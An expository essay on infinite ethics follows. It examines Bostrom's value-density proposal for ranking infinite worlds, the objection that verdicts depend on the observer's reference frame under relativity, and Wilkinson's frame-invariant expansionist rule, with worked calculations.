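# Ranking infinite worlds by value density, and the objection from relativity

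## Infinite worlds and Bostrom's value density

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely many good and bad things. Its central problem is how to compare such worlds. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, are aggregative, meaning that they take the value of a world to be the sum of the values of its parts, such as lives, experiences and societies. Of two finite worlds, the one with the larger sum is better. But an infinite world may have no sum, and then the theory gives no ranking.

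One proposed repair is to replace the sum of value with the average value per unit of space and time, measured over regions that grow without limit. In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) described this idea, under the name "value-density", and raised several objections to it. Another objection comes from relativity, because observers in relative motion disagree about distances and times, and so about which events fall inside a region.

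### Why infinite totals leave nothing to choose

The size of a finite universe does not make what people do in it less important. Even if a hundred thousand other planets have had holocausts of their own, the one on Earth still added millions of destroyed lives to the total.

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount ε, it contains infinitely many items with a value of at least ε and infinitely many with a value of −ε or lower. The fixed minimum matters because infinitely many ever-smaller goods can add up to a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, but infinitely many goods of size ε or more cannot.

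The good in such a world is infinite, the bad is infinite, and the net total is undefined because it depends on how the values are grouped. Suppose there are infinitely many items worth k and infinitely many worth −k, where k is positive. If they are grouped as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + …, each bracket is worth k, so the sum diverges to plus infinity. If the same items are grouped as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + …, each bracket is worth −k, so the sum diverges to minus infinity.

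Neither saving a life nor committing a murder changes the totals, because a finite change to an infinite quantity leaves it the same. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis, meaning that no act is better than any other, and causing a holocaust is on a par with preventing one. He thinks any theory with this implication refutes itself. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes the problem partly to the number system, since standard summation has only one positive infinity and therefore makes all infinitely valuable things equal.

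The problem matters in practice because there is reason to think the universe is infinite. In the standard Big Bang model with the simplest topology, a flat or open universe is infinite in space, and the data Bostrom cites favour one of those two. Such a universe would have infinitely many planets and, with probability one, infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Even without certainty, any non-zero probability of a canonically infinite world is enough to leave the expected value of every act undefined.

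### Comparing worlds over growing regions

Some infinite worlds nevertheless look easy to rank. Bostrom imagines a person who has always lived and always will, and whose days have one of these two patterns of well-being:

…, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …

…, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

Both lives have infinite total value. Neither has a first day, so a running total cannot show which is better, because by any given day the person has already enjoyed an infinite amount in both. However, the 3-2 life averages 2.5 a day and the 4-0 life averages 2. The 4-0 life can contain more value on a single day, and the two lives tie at 8 over three days beginning with a 4, but every unbroken stretch of four or more days contains more value in the 3-2 life.

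Bostrom turns this observation into a rule called SBI2, the second "strengthened basic idea", which he adapts from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Suppose two worlds have the same locations, meaning the same value-bearing parts, which here are days. The first world is better if every bounded region can be expanded into a larger bounded region such that the first world has the larger sum of value in that region and in every further bounded expansion of it. Rules of this kind are called expansionism. They rank two worlds by which has the larger sum in all sufficiently large members of a family of growing regions. Wilkinson develops a version for four-dimensional spacetime in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*.

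SBI2 only ranks worlds, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to act under uncertainty. Suppose the choice is between the 4-0 world for certain and a gamble that yields the 3-2 world with probability p and otherwise a world of nothing but 1s. SBI2 ranks the 3-2 world first, the 4-0 world second and the world of 1s last, but this order doesn't determine how large p must be for the gamble to be worth taking. With the worlds' averages, we can calculate the gamble's expected value as 2.5p + 1(1 − p), which exceeds the 4-0 world's average of 2 when p is above two thirds.

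John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a numerical scale for an individual from that person's preferences among gambles. Bostrom replies that building one from the order of infinite worlds in the same way would require a ranking of gambles over those worlds, which is missing. An individual already has preferences among gambles, but here the moral theory would have to supply the ranking.

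### The physics the definition needs

Days on a line have an obvious order and an obvious length. Spacetime, the four-dimensional whole of places and times, is more awkward.

A reference frame is the set of times and places that an observer moving at a constant velocity assigns to events. According to special relativity, no experiment can identify one frame as being at rest, and observers in different frames disagree about lengths, durations and even whether two events are simultaneous. For example, if two events are simultaneous and three light-years apart in one frame, an observer travelling along the line between them at four fifths of the speed of light will measure them as four years apart in time and five light-years apart in space.

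A foliation divides spacetime into slices, each treated as all of space at one time. Each reference frame has a different foliation, so there is no single division of spacetime into moments.

Observers do agree on the spacetime interval between two events. This is the squared distance in space minus the squared time, in units where light has speed 1:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²

For the pair of events above, it is 9 − 0 in one frame and 25 − 16 in the other, so 9 in both. Observers also agree on light cones. A person's future light cone at a given moment contains all events that a signal sent from their location at that moment, at light speed or slower, could reach. Their past light cone contains all events from which such a signal could have reached them at that moment. If relativity is right, a person's choice can affect only events in their future light cone.

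### The definition and its divisor

To define value density, Bostrom assumes that the universe is roughly homogeneous on a sufficiently large scale. A "hypersphere", the higher-dimensional counterpart of a ball, with finite radius r around a spacetime point p contains a finite amount of positive value, V⁺, and a finite amount of negative value, V⁻. The net value, V⁺ − V⁻, is divided by the size of the region. If the result approaches a constant k as r grows, and k is the same for every p, then k is the value density of the world.

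Requiring the limit to be the same from every starting point excludes worlds such as …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, …, where the average around any day equals that day's own value, so the limit always exists but differs from day to day. The requirement adds little if the amount of value per unit of volume is bounded. As two balls with centres a fixed distance apart grow, the fraction of their volume that they don't share shrinks to zero, so it makes no difference in the limit.

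The printed formula has a slip in it. It divides the net value by |r|, the magnitude of the radius. That suits a one-dimensional world, give or take a harmless factor of two: the days within r of a given day cover a length of 2r, so the 3-2 life scores 5 instead of 2.5 and the 4-0 life scores 4 instead of 2. It does not suit spacetime. In a homogeneous four-dimensional world the net value inside the ball grows with r⁴, and dividing by r leaves a quantity that still grows with r³. Every world with more good than bad would score plus infinity, which is the trouble the definition was meant to cure. The divisor has to be the volume, as in the definition that Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, gives:

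k = lim (V⁺ − V⁻) / V(r) as r → ∞, where V(r) = (π²/2) r⁴ in four-dimensional Euclidean space

Since Bostrom glosses density as "average value", this is presumably what he intended.

A second difficulty is that Bostrom describes the radius as a spacetime interval. Taken literally, this means V⁺ and V⁻ can no longer be assumed finite. The points whose interval from p is below some bound form a region that extends forever along the light cone, and Wilkinson points out that such a region has infinite volume and can contain infinite value. A workable definition needs a bounded shape. The natural candidate is the Euclidean ball, which treats time as a fourth dimension of space and adds Δt² where the interval subtracts it, although its shape depends on the frame.

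### What density offers, and what it costs

The case for density is that k is an ordinary number, so one can compare acts by their expected density with no change to standard decision theory. Density also settles some comparisons that SBI2 leaves open. For example, SBI2 can't rank a world of zeros against the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, because the second world's running total repeats 1, −1, 0 forever and neither world ever takes a permanent lead. Both worlds have density zero, so they count as equally good.

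A drawback of ranking worlds by value density is that the location of value matters. Bostrom illustrates this with Hotel Hilbert, which has infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. If the guests' well-being follows the pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …, the density is two thirds; if it follows 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, the density is one third. Yet both arrangements have the same number of happy guests and the same number of unhappy ones, in the sense that each group can be paired one to one with its counterpart in the other arrangement. The guests can therefore turn the worse arrangement into the better one by swapping rooms, although nobody arrives, leaves or becomes better off. This is hard to accept for a classical utilitarian, who holds that a person's location has no moral weight of its own.

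SBI2 has the same defect, and in one respect it is worse. Vallentyne's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) shows that ranking by running totals conflicts with indifference to infinite reordering even when every value moves by at most two places. Such moves can turn 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … into 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, whose running total is always higher. Both sequences have a density of one half, and changing a density requires moves over ever longer distances, like those in the hotel. Bostrom allows that sensitivity to pattern might be a fairly minor concession, since it arises only when infinitely many people move and leaves finite ethics unchanged.

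Some worlds have no density. Bostrom's example of a gamble that SBI2 cannot handle involves worlds whose values climb forever, such as 4, 5, 6, 7, …, and density cannot handle it either, because the averages climb forever too. Density also fails if a single location can have infinite value or if some locations lie infinitely far from others. Where a density does exist, it may still describe the world badly. A line with 1 at every place to the left and −1 at every place to the right has density zero from every starting point, though the left side averages 1 and the right side averages −1.

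Density also does not reflect a world's size. An aggregative theory must prefer a large happy world to a small one with the same average, so k cannot be the whole measure of a world's value. Bostrom's remedy is to rank every infinite world of positive density above all finite worlds, and every infinite world of negative density below them. This leads to what he calls the fanaticism problem. If an infinite good outranks every finite one, then the slightest increase in its probability justifies any finite sacrifice. His illustration, aimed at a related rule, is an act that destroys a million human species for a 0.00000000000001 per cent greater chance of infinite good. Bostrom sees no reason why such remote chances should be exactly cancelled by equal chances of infinite harm, since the probabilities rest partly on hunches and loose analogies.

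His verdict is that value density is "woefully incomplete" and, taken alone, a "non-starter".

### Single acts and classes of acts

For a theory meant to cure paralysis, though, the worst defect is that it still ranks all acts with finite effects equally. Suppose an act changes the net value of the world by a finite amount D. Once the growing ball is large enough to contain all the effects, the act has changed the average value inside it by D / V(r), where V(r) is the ball's volume. This change goes to zero as r grows, whatever D is, so the value density k stays the same whether the act saves one life, saves a billion or loses a billion.

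An act can add infinite value without changing the value density. Suppose an act leads to one extra happy life per century, forever, in one place. The value it adds within a ball of radius r grows in proportion to r, but the ball's volume grows with r⁴, so the added density approaches zero. To change the density, a person would have to add a steady amount of value per unit of volume across something like the whole future light cone, which in flat spacetime fills about nine per cent of a very large Euclidean ball.

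Unlike density, expansionist rules can count a finite difference in value. Under SBI2, one extra unit of value anywhere puts a world permanently ahead of an otherwise identical one. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, base a principle called Sum of Differences on this idea. It subtracts one world's value from the other's at each location and adds up the differences, if the sum is well defined. They extend it to uncertain prospects by weighting the values with probabilities, which weakens Bostrom's complaint that rankings alone are no use for decisions under risk. But the principle does not rank the 3-2 and 4-0 lives, because their differences run −1, 2, −1, 2, … without a definite sum. Density does rank those lives, although it gives no answer about saving a life.

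Bostrom agrees that density is "useless without class action". He uses "class action" to mean judging a larger unit that the individual act belongs to. That unit might be a moral rule that infinitely many people follow, or the set of all a person's exact copies, which Bostrom writes as "YOU". An infinite universe plausibly contains infinitely many such copies. If they are spread roughly evenly through spacetime and each saves a drowning child, the density of well-being rises by a finite amount, equal to the number of copies per unit of volume times the good each one does.

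Under evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it is evidence for, one person's decision to save the child can get credit for what the copies do, because it is evidence that they decide the same way. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, the decision gets no such credit, though Bostrom notes that the theory's adherents could adopt class action as a separate moral postulate. Either way, the result is odd, because someone who had no copies, and whose conduct was evidence about nobody else's, could rescue the child without improving the world.

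Class action also partly reduces the problem of fanaticism. If ordinary kindness is linked to an infinite good through the copies, that link is far stronger than any speculative link to deities or to future technologies of infinite power, so it dominates the calculation. This advantage disappears if larger infinities can outweigh the ordinary kind, so Bostrom adds a filter, a version of what he calls "infinity shades", that excludes scenarios containing them. Worlds to which density does not apply must also be excluded.

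Such filters can distort decisions. In Bostrom's example, a research council chooses between a physics group whose theory implies an infinite world and a slightly weaker group whose theory implies a finite one. A council that ignores all infinite scenarios funds the weaker group, because it has excluded the possibilities in which the stronger group is right. Ignoring only the higher infinities makes such mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

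Bostrom keeps the combination of value density, class action and the filter as one of a few worth considering, alongside rivals built on hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite ones. He does not claim that it succeeds. The drawbacks he lists are the moral weight given to the pattern of value, a possible further departure from aggregative ethics through class action, the distortions of the filter and a remaining threat of fanaticism. Keeping the last two in check requires an empirical assumption that people are unlikely to meet the cases where the theory goes wrong, so the combination cannot satisfy anyone who wants a moral theory to hold in every possible world. He leaves readers to judge whether aggregative consequentialism is worth these drawbacks. None of the drawbacks he lists concerns the shape of the hypersphere or the motion of whoever measures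 it.

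## How the verdict depends on region and reference frame

If two observers in relative motion each draw a Euclidean ball around the same event, the two balls contain different events. The observers may then calculate different densities for the same world.

### Who raised the objection, and against what

The objection began as a criticism of another rule, which Vallentyne proposed in 1993. Under that rule, one act produces more utility than another if its running total is always higher from some time onwards. Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, used two endless sequences of events, C₁, C₂, C₃, … and D₁, D₂, D₃, …, to show that the result can depend on the reference frame. Each C is worth 1, D₁ is worth −½ and every later D is worth −1. In one frame each C coincides with the D of the same number, so the running total is ½ after the first pair and stays there. In another frame D₁ comes first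 and each C coincides with the next D, so the total is −½ after D₁ and stays there. In the first frame, therefore, an act that brings about both sequences is better than an act that prevents them, but in the second frame it is worse.

An observer can be in Cain's second frame without moving at an extreme speed. Suppose the Cs happen once a year on one planet and the Ds once a year on another, a hundred light-years away and at rest relative to the first. An observer travelling from the first planet towards the second at one per cent of the speed of light is in that frame.

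Wilkinson credits the objection to Cain and to Arntzenius's *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014). Pivato writes in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* that, as far as he knows, Arntzenius was the first to raise it, but Cain's article is nineteen years older. Arntzenius's own proposal is a form of expansionism. According to Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing*, it compares acts by their expected value inside growing regions, and Arntzenius also criticises attempts to measure infinite worlds with hyperreal numbers.

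Wilkinson's main target is expansionism too. He adds that similar examples count against Bostrom, and cites the page where Bostrom begins his survey of new aggregation rules, starting with expansionism. The definition of value density comes seven pages later. Wilkinson does not work out a case against density, so checking whether it has the same fault requires a separate calculation.

### One planet at two speeds

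Wilkinson's main example is a planet called Erid, whose civilisation will last forever. Its people are born at regular intervals and have equally happy lives. A space traveller can pass by or visit. A visit would slightly disturb Erid's star and planets and leave the whole system moving at a different velocity, but nobody's life would be better or worse, so the two outcomes seem equally good.

Expansionism over Euclidean balls ranks the stationary and moving outcomes differently. Suppose the moving Erid travels at four fifths of the speed of light, and one life begins each year by the planet's own clocks. In the frame of the stationary Erid, the moving planet's clocks run slow, so its births are 5/3 of a year apart. Each birth also happens further away in space. The nth birth on the stationary planet is n units from the starting point, while the nth birth on the moving planet is about 2.13n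 units away. A ball with a radius of 100 therefore contains 100 births if Erid is stationary and only 46 if it is moving, and the stationary outcome stays ahead as the ball grows. But people on the moving planet can equally well regard themselves as at rest, and if the balls are drawn in their frame, the moving outcome ranks higher.

The argument does not depend on how fast the planet moves. A version of the problem arises even in Newtonian physics, where clocks do not slow down, because a moving planet still traces a longer path through a spacetime diagram than a stationary one.

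Bostrom's printed formula, which divides by the radius, reproduces the reversal. If each life is worth 1, a stationary Erid scores 1 and an Erid moving at speed v scores

√((1 − v²) / (1 + v²))

This is about 0.47 at four fifths of light speed. In the moving planet's frame, the two scores change places.

With volume as the divisor, both outcomes score 0 in both frames. That is the right verdict here, but only because value confined to one place never changes the density. The score would still be 0 if Erid's people were miserable. A hyperreal average could include the civilisation's value as an infinitesimal amount, but if it used the same balls, the reversal would return at the infinitesimal scale. Ord accepts in *Evaluating the Infinite* that special and general relativity raise many problems for evaluating infinite spaces, and that the hyperreal theory needs much more development before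 it could work in a physically realistic universe.

### A reversal with volume as the divisor

A difference between two worlds changes a density measured by volume only if it covers a fixed share of spacetime. The illustration below uses one dimension of space, so volume becomes area and the ball becomes a disc.

World A has a value of 1 per unit area wherever |x| is less than |t|/2, and no value elsewhere. Its inhabited zone shrinks at half the speed of light until t = 0, then spreads out again at the same speed. World B has a value of 0.25 per unit area everywhere. (Adding equal amounts of good and bad throughout would make both worlds canonically infinite and leave these net values unchanged.)

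In a large disc, A's inhabited zone fills two opposite wedges of about 53.1 degrees each. That is 106.3 degrees out of 360, so A has a density of 0.295 and ranks above B. The limit is the same from every starting point.

For an observer moving to the right at half the speed of light, the right-hand edge of the zone is stationary after t = 0, and the left-hand edge recedes at 0.8 times the speed of light. Each wedge is now only about 38.7 degrees wide. A's density falls to 0.215 while B's remains 0.25, so B ranks above A.

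Both observers have reasoned correctly. In the first observer's diagram, the second observer's disc is an ellipse. Compared with the first observer's disc, it is stretched by a factor of √3 along one of the two directions in which light travels and compressed by the same factor along the other. The ellipse has the same area as the disc but covers less of the inhabited zone. A similar reversal occurs with three dimensions of space, though the numbers are different.

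Cain's article opens with an expanding zone like this, a sphere that grows by a foot in diameter every year. Everyone inside it suffers, while everyone outside it is happy.

The shape of the region would matter even without relativity. To draw a ball in spacetime, one has to decide how many metres count as equal to one second. If the regions extend twice as far in time as in the disc above, A's density is 0.5. If they extend half as far, it is 0.156, below B's. The speed of light provides a natural conversion between metres and seconds, but observers in relative motion still disagree about the distances and durations between events.

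Density does not depend on how fast the regions grow, an advantage over Arntzenius's rule. Meacham describes an agent who can leave infinitely many babies with their candy, so that each has a utility of 2, or steal it all, so that each has 1. The agent doesn't know whether spacetime is Newtonian or relativistic. Doing nothing makes the Newtonian option 90 per cent likely, and stealing makes it 50 per cent likely. The two kinds of spacetime have no shared measure of size, so the regions can grow ten times faster in the relativistic outcomes. At the ith step, the expected total is then 3.8i for doing nothing and 5.5i for stealing. Other growth rates favour doing nothing, so the rule does not rank stealing as worse. If the babies were evenly spread through spacetime, density would rank stealing as worse at any growth rate, since it divides each total by the size of the region.

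### Averaging over slices of time

One could avoid using four-dimensional balls by averaging value over all of space at each time. This requires choosing a foliation, and that choice can change the result much more drastically.

Suppose value is −1 per unit volume everywhere before t = 0 and +1 everywhere afterwards. In this frame, every time slice after t = 0 averages +1. A moving observer's slices are tilted, so each one crosses from the bad era into the good one. Half of the slice has value −1 and the other half +1, so the average over a growing stretch of it tends to 0. This holds for every slice, however late, and for an observer moving at any speed, even walking pace.

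In the first frame, a rule that ranked worlds by their later slices would put this world above one with a constant value of 0.5, but in every moving frame it would put this world below. Euclidean balls avoid this disagreement in this case, because the boundary between the eras cuts any large ball almost exactly in half, so all observers find a density of 0.

### Does homogeneity remove the problem?

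Bostrom has a partial defence, because he applies value density only to worlds that are roughly homogeneous on a large scale, and world A is not.

For truly homogeneous worlds the defence works. A change of frame with relative velocity v replaces x and t with

x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²) and t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²)

Switching to a frame moving at speed v multiplies areas in the plane of time and the direction of motion by (1 − v²)/(1 − v²), which is 1. The other two dimensions of space do not change, so four-dimensional volume is Lorentz-invariant. If the average value in every sufficiently large block of spacetime is close to k, it is also close to k in a large ellipsoid, because one can cut the ellipsoid into such blocks. All observers then find the same density.

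However, the homogeneity has to extend through time as well as space. A universe that looks the same everywhere at any one moment can still contain a lifeless era and an inhabited one. Bostrom's requirement that the limit be the same from every starting point does not guarantee homogeneity, since world A meets it without being homogeneous.

Homogeneity is also hard to assume when an agent is choosing between worlds. If an act affects only its future light cone, those worlds are identical outside that cone. If both were homogeneous, both would have the density of the region they share. So whenever the worlds differ in density, at least one is not homogeneous, and a reversal is possible.

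For example, suppose an agent at x = 0 and t = 0 can start one of two projects in an otherwise empty world with one dimension of space. The first spreads outwards at half the speed of light and creates a value of 1 per unit area. The second creates only 0.5 per unit area but fills the whole future light cone. The first project has a density of 0.148 and the second 0.125. For an observer moving at half the speed of light, the first drops to 0.107 while the second stays at 0.125, because the light cone is the same for all observers.

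Bostrom's class action offers a way to avoid this problem. If the agent's copies are spread evenly through spacetime, their shared choice changes the whole world evenly, so the world can be homogeneous whichever option they choose. His combined theory is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than density alone.

### Picking out one frame

A defender of density could instead hold that one frame is the correct one. *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, a LessWrong post, takes this position on a puzzle similar to Erid. Two people pass each other in fast spaceships. One has an implant that gives her a burst of euphoria every second, and the other has an implant that gives him an equally strong burst of discomfort every second. In each person's frame, the other's bursts come less often, so the two frames yield opposite verdicts on whether the implants together do more good than harm. The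 post argues that the predictions of relativity are compatible with a single true rest frame that no experiment can detect, and recommends believing in one.

One commenter objects that moral philosophy cannot produce new knowledge of physics. Another replies that a theory loses credibility if it has an implication one is sure is false, whatever the implication is about. Even if the second commenter is right, an undetectable frame would not help someone who has to choose, because nobody could find out whether world A or world B was better. That person also could not treat every frame as equally likely, because any measure that treats all frames alike gives the range of possible velocities an infinite size, and a total probability of one cannot be spread evenly over it. A third commenter suggests giving more weight to frames with simpler descriptions, but the simplicity of a velocity's description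 depends on the frame used to describe it.

Galaxies and the radiation left over from the Big Bang define a frame that people can detect, in which the universe looks almost the same in all directions. This is compatible with relativity, which requires the laws of physics, but not the motion of matter, to be the same in every frame. It also weakens Wilkinson's claim that any way of specifying rest is arbitrary. An agent's options share a past, so they will usually share this frame too, and A and B would then have a definite order.

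But it is hard to see why the average motion of gas and radiation should determine how much lives are worth. The proposal also fails for worlds in which matter has no typical motion, and it gives no clear answer when the typical motions in the two worlds being compared differ. In an expanding universe, the states of rest at distant places also do not combine into a single frame of special relativity.

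### Relative verdicts and agreement between frames

If no frame is special, each judge could use their own frame. World A would be better than B for one person and worse for another, and both would be right. Changing the verdict on this pair takes a speed of about 38 per cent of the speed of light, but a very small speed would be enough if B's density were just below 0.295.

Wilkinson finds this absurd. He thinks the goodness of an outcome should not depend on facts about the agent, although what the agent ought to do may. He argues that even people who think moral truth varies between cultures should hesitate to say that an outcome improves when somebody speeds up. A comment on the forum post *Timeline utilitarianism* adds that people could disagree about what is right even if they had the same moral beliefs and their empirical beliefs differed only in their choice of frame.

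Acceleration makes the problem worse. Wilkinson notes that if the regions follow an agent's changing motion, later regions may not contain earlier ones, and together they may never cover all of spacetime. The calculation would then leave out some value.

Cain ends his article by suggesting, more cautiously, that Vallentyne's rule might apply only when all frames give the same result. Wilkinson considers the same restriction for expansionism and rejects it because it leaves the two Erid outcomes unranked. He says a theory that cannot compare them is seriously inadequate.

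Density works better for Erid, since all observers give both outcomes a score of 0, but it still cannot settle many other comparisons. A's density is highest in the first frame and approaches zero as the observer's speed approaches that of light. A rule that required the same ranking in all frames therefore could not rank A against any uniform world with a density between 0 and 0.295.

Treating such pairs as equally good is no better, because A would then be exactly as good as both a uniform world of density 0.25 and one of density 0.26, although the 0.26 world is better than the 0.25 world in every frame. In an early conference abstract, *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, Wilkinson warns that such ties expose an agent to money pumps. Someone with the 0.26 world would be willing to swap it for A, swap A for the 0.25 world, and then pay to get the 0.26 world back.

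### Regions that all observers can draw

The remaining option is to find regions that do not depend on a frame. Wilkinson discusses two candidates from Arntzenius's article.

Arntzenius credits the first to Cian Dorr. It starts with two events, one later than the other for all observers. The region is everything in both the future light cone of the earlier event and the past light cone of the later one. In one dimension of space, this double light cone is a diamond with the two events at its tips. It has a finite volume, and all observers who start with the same two events draw the same region.

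However, someone has to choose the events that form each diamond's tips. A natural choice is to place them at the same position in space, at equal times before and after the starting point, but observers in relative motion disagree about what counts as the same position. With these diamonds, world A has a density of 1/3 in its original frame and 2/9 in the frame moving at half the speed of light. B's density of 1/4 lies between them, so the ranking still reverses. Wilkinson shows that the two Erid outcomes also swap ranks under expansionism with these diamonds. Requiring every choice of tips to give the same result would bring back the problems of requiring all frames to agree.

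The second candidate uses the spacetime interval, as in the literal reading of Bostrom's definition, so all observers draw the same regions. It also has the pleasing result that the two Erid outcomes tie if the moving and stationary planets start from the same point. The nth birth is then the same interval from that point in both outcomes, so matching births enter the region together.

The trouble is again their infinite volume. One example is the set of all events for which s², the square of the interval from the starting point, lies between −1 and 1, with distances in light-years and times in years. At a large time t, these events form a thin spherical shell around the edge of the light cone. The shell is about 1/t light-years thick and has a surface area of about 4πt², so its volume is about 4πt. After a thousand years, it is a thousandth of a light-year thick but contains more than 12,000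 cubic light-years. The shell's volume keeps growing, so the total over all times is infinite.

Wilkinson's conference abstract stated that such regions have only finite volume. His later paper corrects this and uses a pair of worlds to show the problem. In one world, an infinite sequence of valuable events runs to the right along a ray of light from the starting point, and in the other, a matching sequence runs to the left. Every event in both sequences is at interval zero from the starting point, so even the smallest region contains all of them. The difference in value between the two worlds is therefore infinity minus infinity.

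Dividing by volume does not solve this problem for density. In a homogeneous world with both good and bad lives, V⁺, V⁻ and the volume are all infinite at every radius, so the ratio is undefined and has no limit. Wilkinson's own rule keeps the interval but uses only starting points from which the regions contain a finite difference in value.

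## Wilkinson's reply: regions on which all observers agree

In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (*Erkenntnis*, 2022), Wilkinson proposes adding up the difference in value between two worlds over growing regions, rather than using averages. Spacetime intervals set the boundaries of these regions, so all observers agree on them. The regions have infinite volume, which would normally leave the sum undefined. Wilkinson avoids this by counting only what the agent's choice can change.

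### Making the overlap finite

If an agent's acts have effects only inside the agent's future light cone, the worlds the agent chooses between are identical outside it and do not differ in value there. A region can then have infinite volume, as long as only a finite part of it lies inside the cone.

Whether that part is finite depends on the starting point. Suppose the starting point is at x = 0 and t = 0, and the agent is at the same place one unit of time later. Every event in the agent's future light cone has t − |x| of at least 1. If the region extends to a squared interval of 9, its events inside the cone also satisfy

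(t − |x|)(t + |x|) = t² − x² ≤ 9

so t + |x| cannot exceed 9. The overlap ends at t = 3 straight ahead of the agent, and at t = 5 and x = ±4 along the edges of the cone. With one dimension of space, its area is

½ ∫₁⁹ (9/u − 1) du = 9 ln 3 − 4 ≈ 5.89, where u = t − x

With three dimensions of space, the overlap has a volume of about 76.

The area grows as the starting point approaches the agent. It is 26 if the starting point is a tenth of a unit earlier than the agent and 47 if it is a hundredth earlier. It is infinite if the starting point is at the agent's position or anywhere on the edge of the agent's past light cone, so the starting point has to be strictly inside that cone.

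Wilkinson's reply also requires that a finite volume contain only finite value. He argues that it does, because pleasure needs something like a brain, which takes up some minimum amount of space and time. An endless happy life would be an exception if all its value were assigned to one point, so he divides it into shorter events. His earlier abstract, *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, made the stronger assumption that value is proportional to the volume it occupies.

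### The rule

Wilkinson calls his rule Relativistic Spatiotemporal Expansionism, or RSE. It compares two worlds, W₁ and W₂, that have the same spacetime points. If V₁(x) and V₂(x) are the values at point x in the two worlds, the difference within a region that has starting point p and bound r is

D(p, r) = Σ [V₁(x) − V₂(x)], over all x with |s²(x, p)| ≤ r

The rule has two parts:

- W₁ is better than W₂ if, from some starting point, D is finite and positive for all r above some value, and there is no starting point from which D is finite and negative for all sufficiently large r.
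- W₁ and W₂ are equally good if, from some starting point, D is zero for all r above some value, and there is no starting point from which D is positive for all sufficiently large r, or negative for all sufficiently large r.

One starting point can therefore decide the matter if no other opposes it.

RSE handles single acts well. If an act saves one life and changes nothing else, the region eventually includes that life wherever it starts, and from then on it contains more value in the world with the rescue. Value density is the same in both worlds, so it can't be used to rank one above the other.

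RSE also ranks the two spreading projects whose order by density reversed between frames. In the overlap calculated above, the slower but denser project has a value of 2.1 and the one that fills the whole future light cone has 2.9. As r grows, the slower project's total grows in proportion to r and the other's grows roughly as r ln r, so the faster project ranks higher from every starting point that gives a finite difference. However, it would still rank higher if the slower project created a million times as much value per unit area, which is hard to accept.

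### Starting points that disagree

Wilkinson ranks the moving and stationary Erid outcomes as equally good, because matching births cancel if the regions start where the planet's two possible paths separate. He adds that if the regions started anywhere else, the difference in value between the outcomes would be zero beyond some stage.

That last claim is mistaken. Suppose again that the moving planet travels at four fifths of the speed of light and that each planet has one birth a year by its own clocks. Let the regions start at the stationary planet's position, three years before the paths separate. Ignoring the sign, the squared interval from that point to the nth birth is n² + 6n + 9 on the stationary planet and n² + 10n + 9 on the moving one. A region with a bound of 10,000 contains 97 stationary births and 95 moving ones, and the stationary outcome stays ahead by one or two births however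 large the bound becomes. If the regions instead start three years back along the moving planet's path, extended backwards, the counts are swapped. Since each outcome is ahead from one of these starting points, RSE as Wilkinson defines it does not rank them.

The same thing happens with the two worlds whose matching sequences of events run right and left along light rays, this time starting from the agent. Wilkinson uses this pair to show RSE's advantage. When the starting point is directly before the agent, each event on the right enters the region together with its counterpart on the left, so the difference stays at zero. Wilkinson says that for other starting points in the agent's past, the difference departs from zero for shorter and shorter intervals.

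But suppose the events are one unit apart and the starting point is one unit earlier than the agent and half a unit to the left. The nth event's squared interval from the starting point is n + 0.75 on the right and 3n + 0.75 on the left. With a bound of 301, the region contains 300 events on the right and 100 on the left, and the gap grows as the bound increases. The mirror-image starting point favours the left by the same amount, so RSE does not rank this pair either.

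The disagreement arises because each starting point inside the agent's past light cone corresponds to the velocity of an observer who travels from there to the agent in a straight line. An observer coming from the off-centre point moves to the right at half the speed of light, and in that observer's frame the events on the right are three times as closely spaced as those on the left. Choosing a starting point therefore amounts to choosing a frame. All observers agree on the rankings RSE gives, but it doesn't rank the outcomes in these cases. Wilkinson rejected the proposal to require agreement between all frames because it likewise left the Erid outcomes unranked.

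Choosing one starting point for everyone would restore the verdicts, but nothing in physics seems to single one out. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that physical space is widely held to have no privileged origin.

### Curved spacetime

These calculations assume the flat spacetime of special relativity. In general relativity, matter and energy curve spacetime, so Wilkinson replaces the interval with a measure of distance that accounts for the curvature and that all observers still agree on. He applies it to the spacetime around a single massive body, a good approximation to conditions near the Earth. The regions are somewhat skewed, but if the starting point is in the agent's past, their overlap with the agent's future light cone is still finite.

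Wilkinson conjectures that the overlap also remains finite in an expanding universe, around rotating or charged bodies, and in the nearly empty universe that some cosmologists predict for the far future. He suspects that the method sometimes fails where paths through spacetime can loop back into their own past, but he regards such spacetimes as too exotic to worry about here.

Curvature also makes it harder to say which point in one world corresponds to which point in another. An act that moves matter changes the distances between later events, so a point may have several counterparts in the other world or none. Wilkinson assigns zero where there is no counterpart and adds the values where there are several. He thinks this is enough because RSE needs only the total difference in each region, and the starting point can be outside the part of spacetime that the act affects.

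### Intransitivity and chaos

Wilkinson acknowledges that RSE can be intransitive. Suppose two families each hold an equally enjoyable celebration at home every year forever. The first family can move from mile 0 to mile 1 of a straight road, and the second from mile 10 to mile 12. The worlds before and after the first move are equally good under RSE, because a region expanding from a point midway between the first family's old and new houses always reaches the old and new celebrations together. The worlds before and after the second move are equally good for the same reason. But no starting point is midway between both pairs of houses, and RSE cannot compare the world before both moves with the world after them.

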